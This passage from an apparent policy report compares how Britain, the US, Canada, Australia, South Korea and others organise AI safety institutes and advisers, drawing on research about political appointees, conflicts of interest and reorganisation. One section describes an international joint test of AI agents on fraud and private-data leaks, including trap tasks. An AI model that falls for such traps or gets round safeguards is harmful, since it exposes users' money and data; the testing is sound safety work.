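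### Testers who advise the prime minister

The institute's leaders have been unusually close to prime ministers of both parties:

- Oliver Ilott ran part of Sunak's private office before he became the institute's director. In August 2026 he took charge of the government's new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).
- Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, was the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. She left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, and became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).
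- Henry de Zoete, one of the two directors who signed the November letter, had been Sunak's adviser on AI in 2023.

The new taskforce is separate from the two 2023 taskforces. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it, and it will drive the government's overall AI strategy, according to Koopman (2026) in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

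These connections help the institute's findings reach people who can act on them. By contrast, the US center's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the administration's 2026 decision to block Mythos and Fable, Transformer reported. The connections also carry a risk, because someone who advises a prime minister on strategy may find it awkward to approve a report that undermines that strategy. There is no public evidence that Leung or anyone else softened a finding for this reason. De Zoete's return under a Labour government also suggests that ministers valued his experience more than his party connections.

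### The ethics center that lost its board

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an older British body, went through a more damaging reorganization. Ministers set it up in 2018 to advise on the ethics of data and AI, with a board of outside experts. The government said it would give the center a basis in law but never did. In 2020 the center published a long review of bias in automated decisions about jobs, loans, policing and local services. It recommended that public bodies be required to disclose when they use algorithms in important decisions about people.

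In September 2023, while Sunak was preparing to host the world's first AI safety summit, the government let the board members' terms end and did not replace them. The staff stayed on as part of the technology department. In February 2024 the department renamed them the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, dropping "ethics" from the name and adding "adoption".

The board members were best placed to object in public because they did not work for the minister. After they left, the unit could still do competent work, but nobody outside government had a formal role in choosing its subjects or defending its conclusions. The AI Security Institute kept its leaders and its main research when Kyle renamed it. It also had something companies and foreign governments wanted, which the ethics center had mostly lacked.

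Kyle's letter offered the Fairness Innovation Challenge as a reason the institute did not need to study bias. The challenge was a project of the renamed ethics unit. It had already chosen its four winners in 2024, and its grants totalled a few hundred thousand pounds. Burnham then abolished the department that ran it. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the breakup does not mention bias, and in September 2026 ministers admitted that a "small number of policy areas" still had no department. By then it was harder to say who would deal with biased AI than when Birtwistle had asked.

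## How have other countries reorganized their AI safety bodies?

Governments outside Britain and the United States have mostly kept their AI safety institutes and kept "safety" in their names. Canada and South Korea planned to increase funding for theirs, and Australia founded one. Changes to advisory councils drew more complaints. Australia dropped a planned expert body after 15 months of recruiting, and a Canadian minister filled a task force largely with people from industry. In December 2025 the institutes' international network removed "safety" from its name, and since then it has mainly published guidance on testing methods.

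### Canada's institute and its research arm

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million for five years. An office in the industry ministry runs it and deals with foreign partners, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). Researchers outside that office do most of the scientific work, in two streams. The government directs one through the National Research Council, a federal research organization, which has started 13 projects on subjects such as detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous AI agents. CIFAR, a Canadian nonprofit that funds research, manages the other, in which academics propose the questions.

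CIFAR's program is worth C$27 million, more than half of the institute's original budget. In December 2024 CIFAR announced the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot and the legal scholar Catherine Régis, both professors, as the program's co-directors. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that they planned to start with known and emerging risks instead of the possibility that AI could one day threaten humanity's survival. The program awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, according to Davidson (2026) in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*. It gave ten short grants and started two longer projects, one on AI-generated material in the justice system and the other on AI models' bias against dialects.

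The dialect project illustrates how an outside research arm can make it harder for a minister to stop work on a subject such as bias. The British technology secretary had ruled bias out of the UK institute's work nine months earlier. To do the same, a Canadian minister would have to change the agreement with CIFAR or let it expire, and even then the professors could seek other funding and keep publishing. Research grants are poorly suited to testing unreleased models, though, because that work needs a permanent team that the company trusts and that can start within days.

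The institute has begun to build its own relationships with companies, signing an agreement on research and testing with Cohere, a Canadian developer of large models. In June 2026 the government promised another C$50 million to expand the institute. The ministry's strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, says this is partly so that the institute can carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models".

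### Complaints about Canada's task force

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, appointed the AI Strategy Task Force in September 2025 to advise on the country's AI strategy. Members had October to consult their professional networks. The Government of Canada (2025) lists 28 members under eight themes. Going by their job titles, 12 come from companies or investment firms, three lead groups that promote technology businesses, and seven are academics. Only four members are listed under safe AI and public trust, including Cohere's chief AI officer.

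Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the membership "skewed towards industry voices" in a Canadian Press story published by CKOM. She also said asking members to consult their own networks sounded like "insider networking". The economist Joel Blit liked the government's urgency but agreed the membership leaned toward industry. Solomon's spokesperson replied that the group was diverse in region and sector.

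The Canadian Union of Public Employees had a researcher on the task force, but CUPE (2025) still complained that the membership appeared to favor commercial interests and asked for a range of unions to be included. An article in Policy Options (2025) objected that none of the 27 original members was known to be Black. The government has since added one name to its list, apparently Doyin Adeyemi, a law and business student who holds a fellowship for young Black Canadians. Officials may have added her in response.

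In an open letter of November 6, 2025, *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, about 40 organizations asked ministers to replace the task force with a more representative one and to give the public three more months to comment. They also refused to take part in the consultation and announced their own. Ministers kept the task force, which finished its work when the strategy came out in June 2026.

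The strategy was less one-sided than the critics had feared. Its first chapter, on protecting Canadians, includes the money for the institute and plans for laws on deepfakes, online harms and algorithmic bias. The strategy also aims to raise the share of firms using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034. Ministers wrote the strategy and could ignore advice they disliked, so it is weak evidence about how much the membership mattered. Because of the boycott, some of the people who knew most about harms to the public gave the government no advice through the official process.

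Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney chose a 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence in October 2026. Unlike PCAST in the United States, it includes at least two people who study AI risk professionally, Yoshua Bengio and AI alignment and governance professor Gillian Hadfield (Nichols, 2026, *Federal government launches new national AI council*). Carney's office promised that the council would advise on safety.

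Nonetheless, the council has potential conflicts of interest. Hemmadi (2026) noted in *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* that one member, Jordan Jacobs, runs an investment firm that backed Cohere early. Another, Patrick Pichette, heads a federal agency, although the government describes the council's advice as independent. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the country now has three standing groups of AI advisers, including one set up to advise on risks. If the groups disagree, ministers can follow the advice they prefer.

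### The expert body Australia never appointed

Ed Husic, then Australia's industry minister, announced a permanent AI advisory body in 2024. He also had a temporary expert panel working on mandatory rules, or "guardrails", for risky uses of AI. Officials shortlisted 12 of almost 300 applicants for the permanent body. Tim Ayres, from the same party, replaced Husic in May 2025, and the government never appointed anyone from the shortlist.

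The search had taken 15 months and cost nearly A$200,000, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site. It based its story on documents the Senate had ordered the government to release. The documents showed that the government later told officials to blame the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI" for the decision. The government also dropped the guardrails.

According to Startup Daily, Ayres's spokesperson said that a "more dynamic and responsible approach" had replaced the advisory body and that ministers would still consult experts when needed. Henry Fraser, a law scholar at Queensland University of Technology, wrote that the government had given little explanation for the decision. He dated it to February 2026, whereas Information Age dated it to late 2025.

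The government instead offered an AI Safety Institute, which Ayres announced in November 2025. The institute is part of his department and has reported funding of A$29.9 million. Its tasks include monitoring risks, helping ensure AI companies obey Australian law, and advising on where the law needs updating, according to Information Age. By June 2026 it had a general manager, Kate Conroy, whom the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) named as a member of a committee that reviews the government's own uses of AI.

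Unlike the advisory body, the institute can test models. But like the British ethics center after it lost its board, it has no appointed outsiders who could criticize a minister's policy in public. Consulting experts only when needed also lets ministers choose them after deciding what advice they want. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the institute works closely with the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI and turns the institute's findings into guidance for them. This gives the findings an audience but also ties them to promoting AI.

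### South Korea's institute and a change of government

South Korea put its AI Safety Institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large government-funded laboratory. The safety institute opened in November 2024 with Kim Myuhng-joo, a university professor, as its first director. At the opening, he said the institute was not a regulator and would help Korean companies expand abroad, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. A consortium of 24 companies, universities and research bodies started work with the institute the same day.

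The institute soon faced a harder test than its counterparts in Canada or Australia. A week after it opened, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and he lost office the following April. Lee Jae-myung, from the main opposition party, won the election in June 2025. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reports that Kim was still in charge that October and planned to expand testing in 2026 with sharply increased funding. By contrast, the first director of the US center left within weeks of a change of president.

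The institute also gained a basis in law, which neither the UK institute nor the US center has. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Article 12 covers the institute (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). As originally passed, the article permits but does not require the science minister to operate an institute. The Act also sets rules for when members of the president's AI council must withdraw from a decision, which Trump's order for PCAST did not do.

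ETRI has disadvantages as a host. Soon after the safety institute opened, the Asia Business Daily reported that, as an ETRI affiliate, it lacked staff for international work. ETRI lists the institute as one of its many divisions, alongside laboratories that develop AI. Staff at those laboratories can help with technical problems, but their work also gives the organization that judges AI systems an interest in the systems' success.

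Japan made a similar choice in February 2024, when it set up its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which belongs to the economy ministry. Its first director, Akiko Murakami, came from the private sector. The institute has changed less than the Korean one.

### China's network of existing institutions

China has no single counterpart to the UK institute. In February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, a group of Chinese institutions presented themselves abroad as the China AI Safety and Development Association. Members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a think tank under the industry ministry. The people involved include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science.

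Researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded in 2025 that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions. Its members do the technical work under their own names. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has published tests of dangerous abilities in Chinese and foreign models, although it also builds models.

This arrangement lets China take part in talks between institutes without creating an office that could publish awkward findings. It also means that reorganizing the association would barely affect the laboratories. Outsiders can check the methods that members publish, but they cannot assume that members are free to publish everything, because the state funds or supervises most of them.

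### Eight countries compared

| Country | Where the institute sits | Who controls the top post | Main changes in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Industry ministry, with research through CIFAR and the National Research Council | The ministry; the research program has its own co-directors | Money for expansion; a new advisory council |
| Australia | Industry department | The department | Advisory body dropped; institute created |
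| South Korea | ETRI, a government-funded laboratory | ETRI and the science ministry | A basis in law; more funding |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | The agency and the economy ministry | No change of host |
| China | An association of universities, laboratories and think tanks | Each member has its own head | Association launched |
| India | Electronics ministry's IndiaAI Mission, with universities and other partners | The ministry | Institute announced in January 2025 |
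| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | The university and its government funders | No change of host |
| France | A partnership of four public bodies, with no legal existence of its own | The prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Partnership created in January 2025 |

France and India, like China, built on institutions they already had. The French body is a partnership between the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, a measurement laboratory and a unit that gives regulators technical help. A minister could dissolve such a partnership without closing any of its members. Singapore's institute is the only one in the table hosted by a single university.

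### Why the international network dropped "safety"

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China and India are not members. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator.

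The members gave different reasons. UK ministers said in the government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The head of the Korean institute likewise said the network needed to realign its priorities, but Yoo (2025) added in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* that the British had led the calls for a new name. American officials described their aims more politically, writing in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the US center took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

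The pace of AI development is a reason to improve tests, but it does not explain why the network dropped "safety" from its name. A likelier explanation is that Britain and the United States had both removed the word from their own institutes' names earlier that year, and Washington could more easily support a network without it. No official has said so publicly. The other members, including Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, did not drop the word from their institutes' names. Australia had announced its new AI Safety Institute only two weeks before the network changed its name.

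The new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also fairly describes what the network does. In February 2026 its members published eight points of agreement on evaluation, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and that they should test models in different languages because safeguards that work in one may fail in another. In July the members met in Seoul and completed a longer guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It draws on NIST's guidance, so the Americans still had technical influence.

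But the network cannot enforce what its members agree to. Four months after the February statement on openness, White House officials reportedly told the US center to stop publishing reports on models. In July the Canadian institute published an essay on what evaluators should share. Without mentioning the US center, the essay argued for as much transparency as possible while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards.

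### Did joint testing continue?

The network ran its first two joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Members presented early findings from a third in July 2025 and published the full report in January 2026, under the network's new name. Nine of the ten members took part in the third test, but the United States, which had helped lead the first, did not.

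The third exercise was about AI agents. The British led a part on cyberattacks and Singapore a part on fraud and leaks of private information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe how the second of these worked:

- The team collected 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. Most came from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones.
- Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but had a trap. An agent might have to post a file of tweets, one of which contained a password.
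- Members translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu.
- Two models attempted the tasks with simulated tools, so that no real money or data could go astray. Two other models and human reviewers judged whether each agent had behaved safely.

A single institute would struggle to do this because the work requires native speakers who can tell a refusal from a misunderstanding. But the exercise involved little political risk. The report identifies the models only by letters, so it embarrassed no company or government. The researchers also said they cared more about the methods than the models' scores. This cooperation is useful, but it does not show that the members would jointly publish a damaging result about a named American or Chinese product.

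Joint testing by the whole network seems to have paused since then. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the Seoul meeting's guide and essays but no new joint test, and lists further guidance, especially on agents, as the next step. Smaller groups have been more active. In July, the British and American testers published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which named the product, and the Canadian and Korean institutes signed a cooperation agreement. In October, Canada and Britain agreed to explore coordinated evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

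### Does a research host protect an institute better than a ministry?

Hosting a safety body in a university or laboratory would probably make it harder for a minister to change its findings. The host has its own head, its own reputation and staff who are used to publishing. The minister would have to put pressure on another organization, where people might refuse or talk about it, rather than simply give an instruction within a ministry.

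South Korea is the best evidence that placing an institute outside a ministry protects it from political change. Its institute kept its director and received more money after the opposition took power. But President Lee Jae-myung's government wanted a larger AI program, so it had little reason to weaken the institute. The UK institute also survived a change of governing party, in July 2024, even though it was part of a ministry.

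The US center is the clearest evidence against relying on the host alone. NIST has been a respected measurement agency for more than a century, but the White House still reportedly forced out Collin Burns and halted reports. The president chooses NIST's director. A research host probably protects an institute only if politicians cannot easily replace the host's leaders or quickly withdraw funding. All the institutes are weak on funding, since CIFAR's program depends on a federal agreement, ETRI on the Korean state and Singapore's institute on government grants.

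Canada may eventually provide a better comparison, because its institute has both arrangements. If a future minister turned against research on bias, for example, outsiders could see whether the professors funded through CIFAR kept working on it longer than the government-directed teams. The agreement with Cohere could lead to another test. The government wants to build up "Canadian champions" and would not welcome a harsh report on a Canadian model, so publishing one would be stronger evidence of the institute's independence than its formal structure.

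The record is still too short to settle the question. Most of these institutes are about two years old or younger, and South Korea is the only one of the eight countries in the table where an opposition party has taken power since the institute opened. None of the eight institutes is known to have published a finding that seriously embarrassed its own government. France's presidential election in April 2027 could bring to power someone with no attachment to the partnership that the current government created.

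## Do political appointments and reorganizations make expert bodies worse?

Political appointments and frequent reorganizations probably make expert bodies somewhat worse. Under President George W. Bush, US government programs led by political appointees scored 5 to 6 points lower on a 100-point scale than similar programs led by career managers. Researchers have also found more absenteeism in public bodies that governments keep reorganizing. But none of these studies covers AI testing, and most cannot fully separate the effects of political intervention from its causes.

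### Political appointees and career managers

The political scientist David Lewis (2007), in *Testing Pendleton's Premise*, compared 614 federal programs using scores from the Bush administration's own rating system. Agency staff and examiners from the White House budget office answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each program. Results counted for half of the score, and the program's purpose, planning and management made up the rest. He then looked up who ran the bureau responsible for each program, and found three kinds of chief:

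| | Career managers | Appointees confirmed by the Senate | Appointees within the senior civil service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average program score | 69.6 | 63.5 | 58.7 |
| Average time in the job | 38 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 25% | 37% |
| Had managed in the private sector | 4% | 46% | 52% |

Some of the gap in scores could come from the programs themselves, because appointees tended to run the more expensive ones. Lewis therefore adjusted for factors including each program's type, its budget and the politics when it was created. A gap of 5 to 6 points remained. A difference of that size would move a program from the 5th percentile to the 10th, or from the 90th to the 95th, so replacing an appointee with a career manager would not turn a bad program into a good one.

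Knowledge of the particular bureau seemed to matter most. Chiefs who had worked there before scored about 4 to 5 points higher. Each additional ten months in the job was associated with another 2 to 2.5 points, though the benefit faded after seven years or more. Private management experience, a master's degree and a doctorate made no measurable difference.

Chiefs who had worked in Congress or the White House scored 13 to 14.5 points higher on whether a program had a clear purpose and a sensible design, but no higher overall. This supports part of the case for moving the US center's leaders closer to the White House, since they would probably better understand what the administration wanted to know, but it gives no reason to expect better tests.

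Chiefs with fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the gap between career managers and appointees. But they made up only 7% of the observations, and their bureaus may be unusual in other ways.

The president's budget office helped assign the scores, so they may be biased. Programs created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower, which suggests that politics affected some of the scores. But if graders in the Bush administration were biased, they would presumably have favored Bush's own appointees, so the real gap could be larger than the measured one. The gap also depends on how Lewis measured performance, which is a more serious weakness. When he replaced the numerical scores with the broad grades programs also received, such as "adequate" or "effective", he could no longer detect a clear difference after his adjustments.

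### Loyalty and forecasting

Political appointees have very different backgrounds. In *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, Gallo and Lewis (2012) compared 1,016 programs and found that those led by appointees from the president's campaign or party had lower performance scores than those led by other appointees or by career managers. The likely reason is that these appointees are selected for loyalty. A president who uses a job to reward supporters chooses from a smaller group, few of whom will know the bureau's work.

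By this standard, Fall was a reasonable choice to lead the US center, since he had experience running government research. His three-month tenure is more worrying, because the benefits Lewis measured took years to build up.

Economic forecasting is closer to testing AI models than running a government program is, because forecasters produce technical findings that politicians may want to change. Lewis and two colleagues compared revenue forecasts by American state governments. The most accurate came from offices where either a political appointee led career employees or a career director led employees whom politicians could dismiss. The US center has usually had the first arrangement, with a politically chosen director and NIST's career scientists. The study gives no reason to think this mixture is harmful in itself.

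Another study found that the White House budget office was consistently more optimistic in some of its forecasts for later years than the Social Security Administration, which is less political. Other researchers found no such difference between agencies in the accuracy of forecasts for the current year. This may be because a forecaster who is wrong about the current year soon has to admit it, while an error about a distant year is harder to blame on anyone. If so, politicians could more easily influence an AI institute's judgments about future loss of control than its score for a model on a hacking test that others can repeat. However, the budget office's optimism did not vary with its number of appointees, so appointments may not have been the cause.

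### Advisers with a stake in the answer

Financial interests could bias the advice of even highly qualified experts. Genevieve Pham-Kanter tested this in a 2014 article in *The Milbank Quarterly*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about drugs, such as whether the evidence shows that a drug is safe. Pham-Kanter collected 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, and the financial interests the members had reported.

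Members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of supporting the company, these members would have a 60% chance. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company and none of its competitors had about five times the odds of members without ties, so their chance in the same example would be 83%.

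Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. Their interests may have partly cancelled out, because a competitor might want the drug to fail. Such balancing would probably do little to reduce bias on PCAST, because most of its members' companies could lose from the same finding.

The paid experts might have voted the same way on the drugs without the money, since a company has good reason to hire experts who already like its products. Biased votes also rarely decide a meeting when most members are independent. In a 2006 *JAMA* study of FDA meetings, Peter Lurie and colleagues found that removing the votes of members with conflicts would have made the results less favorable to the drug in most cases but would not have reversed any majority. The same test could not reassure readers about PCAST, because removing the members with conflicts would leave few others.

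Some ties are also easy to miss. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to committee members who represent patients or consumers, some of whom work with advocacy groups that drug companies fund. An AI advisory council could have the same problem with members from universities or nonprofits that take money from AI companies. Adding such members would not make the council independent unless they also declared their organizations' funding.

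### The cost of repeated reorganization

There is little evidence that restructuring makes public services more efficient or changes how they work, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *Stuck on repeat* (2026). Governments often present reorganization as a way to improve a public body, and the article argues that politicians find it easier to show commitment with visible cuts and a new structure than with slow, measured reform.

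Jan Wynen, Koen Verhoest and Bjorn Kleizen, researchers at the University of Antwerp, have studied the effects of repeated reorganizations. They count mergers, splits, new tasks, changes in legal status and similar events in each organization's history, and compare those histories with how staff behave. Their 2019 study used absenteeism as a sign of what they call "repetitive change injury". According to Esade's *Repetitive reform*, the study covered 34 public organizations. Those that had been through intense series of reforms had more absenteeism. The explanation is that people can recover from the stress of a single reorganization, but a rapid series gives them no time to do so.

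Absenteeism is only a rough sign of lost work, and 34 organizations are a small sample. But the team found related effects using other measures. In *More reforms, less innovation?* (2017), Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen concluded that repeated restructuring weakened cultures that encouraged innovation. An AI institute depends heavily on such a culture because its staff must keep inventing harder tests as models pass the old ones.

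The team's later work suggests that reorganization can also lead to self-censorship. Governments create semi-independent agencies partly to keep technical decisions away from daily politics. But *Keeping a watchful eye in times of turmoil?* (Wynen, Kleizen and colleagues, 2020) found that repeated restructuring made agencies pay more attention to political signals. *Just keep silent*, published by the same team that year, linked repeated restructuring to "defensive silence", employees withholding ideas or information because they fear the consequences of speaking up.

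A tester at an AI institute who expects another reorganization might drop a sensitive line of research before anyone orders it, which could do more damage than absenteeism. There would be no instruction for Congress or a journalist to find. *Structural reform histories and perceptions of organizational autonomy*, by Kleizen, Verhoest and Wynen, makes a similar argument about senior managers, who may feel less free to set policy after frequent restructuring even if their formal powers stay the same.

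These studies cover structural changes, so a new name alone would not count. The US center's change to CAISI would count because officials also changed its tasks, but the later switch from "AI" to "SI" would not. The UK institute has been through at least as many structural changes, yet it has the stronger record of finding flaws and publishing on American models. Its larger budget and steadier leadership may have protected it. Two institutes are too few to settle the question, but the comparison suggests that a body can survive several reorganizations if its staff keep their money, their leaders and their permission to publish.

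### Does visible interference reduce trust?

An experiment from the COVID-19 pandemic offers fairly direct evidence that signs of political interference reduce trust. In a study published in *Vaccine* in 2021, Scott Bokemper, Gregory Huber and colleagues asked Americans in 2020 to consider a vaccine that the government had approved either one week before that year's presidential election or one week after it. People who read about approval before the election were less confident that the vaccine was safe and effective, and less willing to take it. The researchers had told neither group that anyone had interfered with the approval, so the date alone made people suspicious.

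The team also found a partial remedy. People were more confident in the vaccine when they read that Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, had endorsed it, even if the approval had come before the election. This fits Cash and colleagues' point that people judge technical work partly by who took part. The finding also suggests that a body led by a respected scientist might keep some trust after an incident that would badly damage an unknown body.

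Surveys from the same period are harder to interpret. According to the health research organization KFF, the share of Americans who trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for reliable information on the coronavirus fell from 83% in April 2020 to 67% in September. During those months the White House shelved the agency's detailed advice on reopening businesses and schools. But trust fell most among Republicans, from 90% to 60%, and few of them were likely to be upset about a Republican president's influence over the agency. Many probably disliked its advice or heard the president criticize it. A government can therefore reduce trust in an expert body by attacking it as well as by controlling it.

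The vaccine experiment tested ordinary people's views of a medicine they might have to take, whereas the main readers of AI test reports are companies, other governments, journalists and researchers. Many of these readers can judge a method for themselves, so they may depend less on clues such as timing. But they also follow AI policy closely and are more likely to notice who has been fired.

### Counting directors

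Researchers have tried to measure central bank independence without relying on laws or public opinion. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries, but they also tried to measure how much freedom the banks had in practice. One measure was the turnover rate of central bank governors, which is the number of changes in governor divided by the number of years.

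They suggested a threshold of 0.2 to 0.25 changes a year, or one new governor every four to five years. Most countries' electoral cycles last at least four years. If governors usually leave sooner than that, each new government can probably install its own, and a governor who wants to stay has to please the politicians in power. Rates in their study ranged from 0.03 in Iceland, where governors lasted 33 years on average, to 0.93 in Argentina, where they lasted about 13 months.

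The same calculation for the US center can run from February 7, 2024, when NIST (2024) announced the center's first leaders, to December 5, 2026, a span of 2.82 years. Kelly left on February 5, 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and Axios reported Fall's resignation in July 2026. Those two departures give a rate of 0.71 a year (2 ÷ 2.82). Counting Burns as well raises the rate to 1.06 a year (3 ÷ 2.82).

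Each figure is defensible. In the account Slashdot quoted, Burns became director and then left, but in Mitchell's account he arguably never became director.

Some researchers also leave out acting heads when they count leadership changes. Under that rule, Fall's departure does not count until a permanent successor arrives. That leaves one completed change, from Kelly to Fall, or two if Burns served between them.

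| What counts as a change | Without Burns | With Burns |
|---|---|---|
| Every departure of a director | 2 changes, 0.71 a year | 3 changes, 1.06 a year |
| Only the arrival of a new permanent director | 1 change, 0.35 a year | 2 changes, 0.71 a year |

All four rates are above the threshold, and the highest is above Argentina's. But they are much weaker evidence than they look, because one departure changes the US center's rate by 0.35, whereas the 1992 study by Cukierman and colleagues had decades of data for each country.

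Chance could explain some of the difference. Suppose a body loses directors at random, at a long-run average of 0.25 a year. Over 2.82 years it would lose two or more about 16% of the time, so the record without Burns could easily be bad luck. It would lose three or more, the count with Burns, only about 3.5% of the time. Whether the US center's turnover looks unusual therefore depends largely on whether one counts Burns's four days in April 2026.

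The center's short history also inflates its turnover rate. It opened a year before a change of president, and Kelly left soon after the change. Her departure weighs heavily in such a short record, whereas quieter periods would balance it over 30 years. The threshold may not suit the job either, because AI specialists can leave for much better-paid company jobs, as Kelly did when she joined Anthropic. Turnover at a technical institute can therefore be high even without political interference.

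In other ways, the rate makes the center look more stable than it was. The center had a named permanent director for only about 15 of the 34 months, and the rate ignores the other months. If the job stayed vacant for another year, the rate without Burns would fall from 0.71 to 0.52, although the center would be no more independent. The rate also doesn't capture obedience, because a compliant governor may keep the job for a decade.

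### Do governments intervene because a body is already failing?

A government has more reason to replace the head of a body that is doing badly. If this is common, researchers will find poor performance alongside political intervention even when the intervention did no harm. There is good evidence that this happens at central banks. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan studied 137 countries in a 2008 paper and found that high inflation made a governor more likely to lose the job. Some of the correlation between turnover and inflation therefore comes from inflation causing turnover, rather than from turnover causing inflation, which is the effect supporters of independence have in mind.

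Presidents might send appointees to the programs that are hardest to run, so Lewis also used a statistical method that jointly estimates who gets the job and how the program scores. It gave him no reason to reject his original results, although such a test can miss a bias. He also considered whether Bush's appointees might have wanted some programs to fail. If so, the gap should have shrunk when he left out programs that Democrats had created while they controlled both Congress and the presidency, but it grew.

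The reorganization research is more exposed to this objection. The absenteeism study follows the same organizations over time, so a permanent difference between them, such as unusually stressful work, cannot easily explain the result. But ministers do not choose which bodies to reorganize at random, so a new problem in an organization could cause both the absenteeism and the next reorganization.

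The objection fits the US center poorly. Nobody in the administration has publicly justified the changes by saying the center's tests were bad. Officials' reported reasons concerned Burns's former employer, security, and coordination. The Federation of American Scientists has praised the center's evaluations. The center did lack money before the White House intervened, but replacing the director did not solve that problem.

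### From program managers and drug committees to AI testers

Of Lewis's findings, the one about time in the job probably applies best to AI institutes. A director needs to learn how the institute's tests work, recruit scarce specialists and persuade companies to share unreleased models, all of which take longer than three months.

Lewis's finding about previous experience in the bureau is much less useful here. The US center is less than three years old, so hardly anyone has worked there long, and most people who know how to test advanced models learned to do it at AI companies. Lewis found that private management experience did not help people run federal programs, but he did not study whether chiefs had technical skills that the government lacked. Reserving the director's job for career officials could exclude the best candidates. A rule that let outsiders serve for several years, with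 strict limits on their financial ties, would fit the evidence better.

Pham-Kanter's results apply better to advisory councils than to institutes, because FDA committees also consist of outsiders who only give advice. The FDA, however, has its own staff to examine the evidence before a committee votes. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, reports that the agency followed its advisers in most cases. When they disagreed, the agency was more likely than its advisers to favor approval. It also consulted committees less often over time. Removing conflicts of interest from a council would accomplish little if officials stopped asking for its advice.

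Political pressure on an AI institute may lead to resignations as well as self-censorship. Many civil servants in the Antwerp studies would have had trouble finding similar work outside government, which gave them a reason to stay and keep quiet. But a skilled AI tester can usually find a better-paid job quickly, and the people with the best offers would probably leave first.

None of these studies measured whether a body published what it found. A program under a career manager could get a high score from the White House budget office and never release an awkward result. The US center still did careful work on GLM-5.2 after the reported halt to its publications, so political pressure had not obviously reduced the quality of the testing. The clearest effect of that pressure so far has been on which results outsiders get to see.

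## Which safeguards protect scientific advice in other fields?

Other fields protect scientific advice by stopping the politicians who receive it from making some decisions alone. In Britain, a parliamentary committee can veto the appointment or dismissal of the chief budget forecaster. US law opens most advisory committee meetings to the public, and the European Union keeps people with recent industry ties off its food safety panels. These safeguards have similar gaps across fields, because governments usually still control the funding and can often weaken a body by leaving its seats empty.

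### How FACA opens up advisory committees

Congress passed FACA in 1972 because many people thought federal advisory committees duplicated one another and lacked proper oversight. Closed-door meetings had also made critics doubt that the committees represented the public, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2010). The act, which vLex's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* outlines, makes an agency that wants regular advice from a group of outsiders take these steps:

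1. Announce the committee publicly and determine that it serves the public interest.
2. Write a charter that defines the committee's purpose.
3. Choose members who are "fairly balanced" in their points of view, given the work they are to do.
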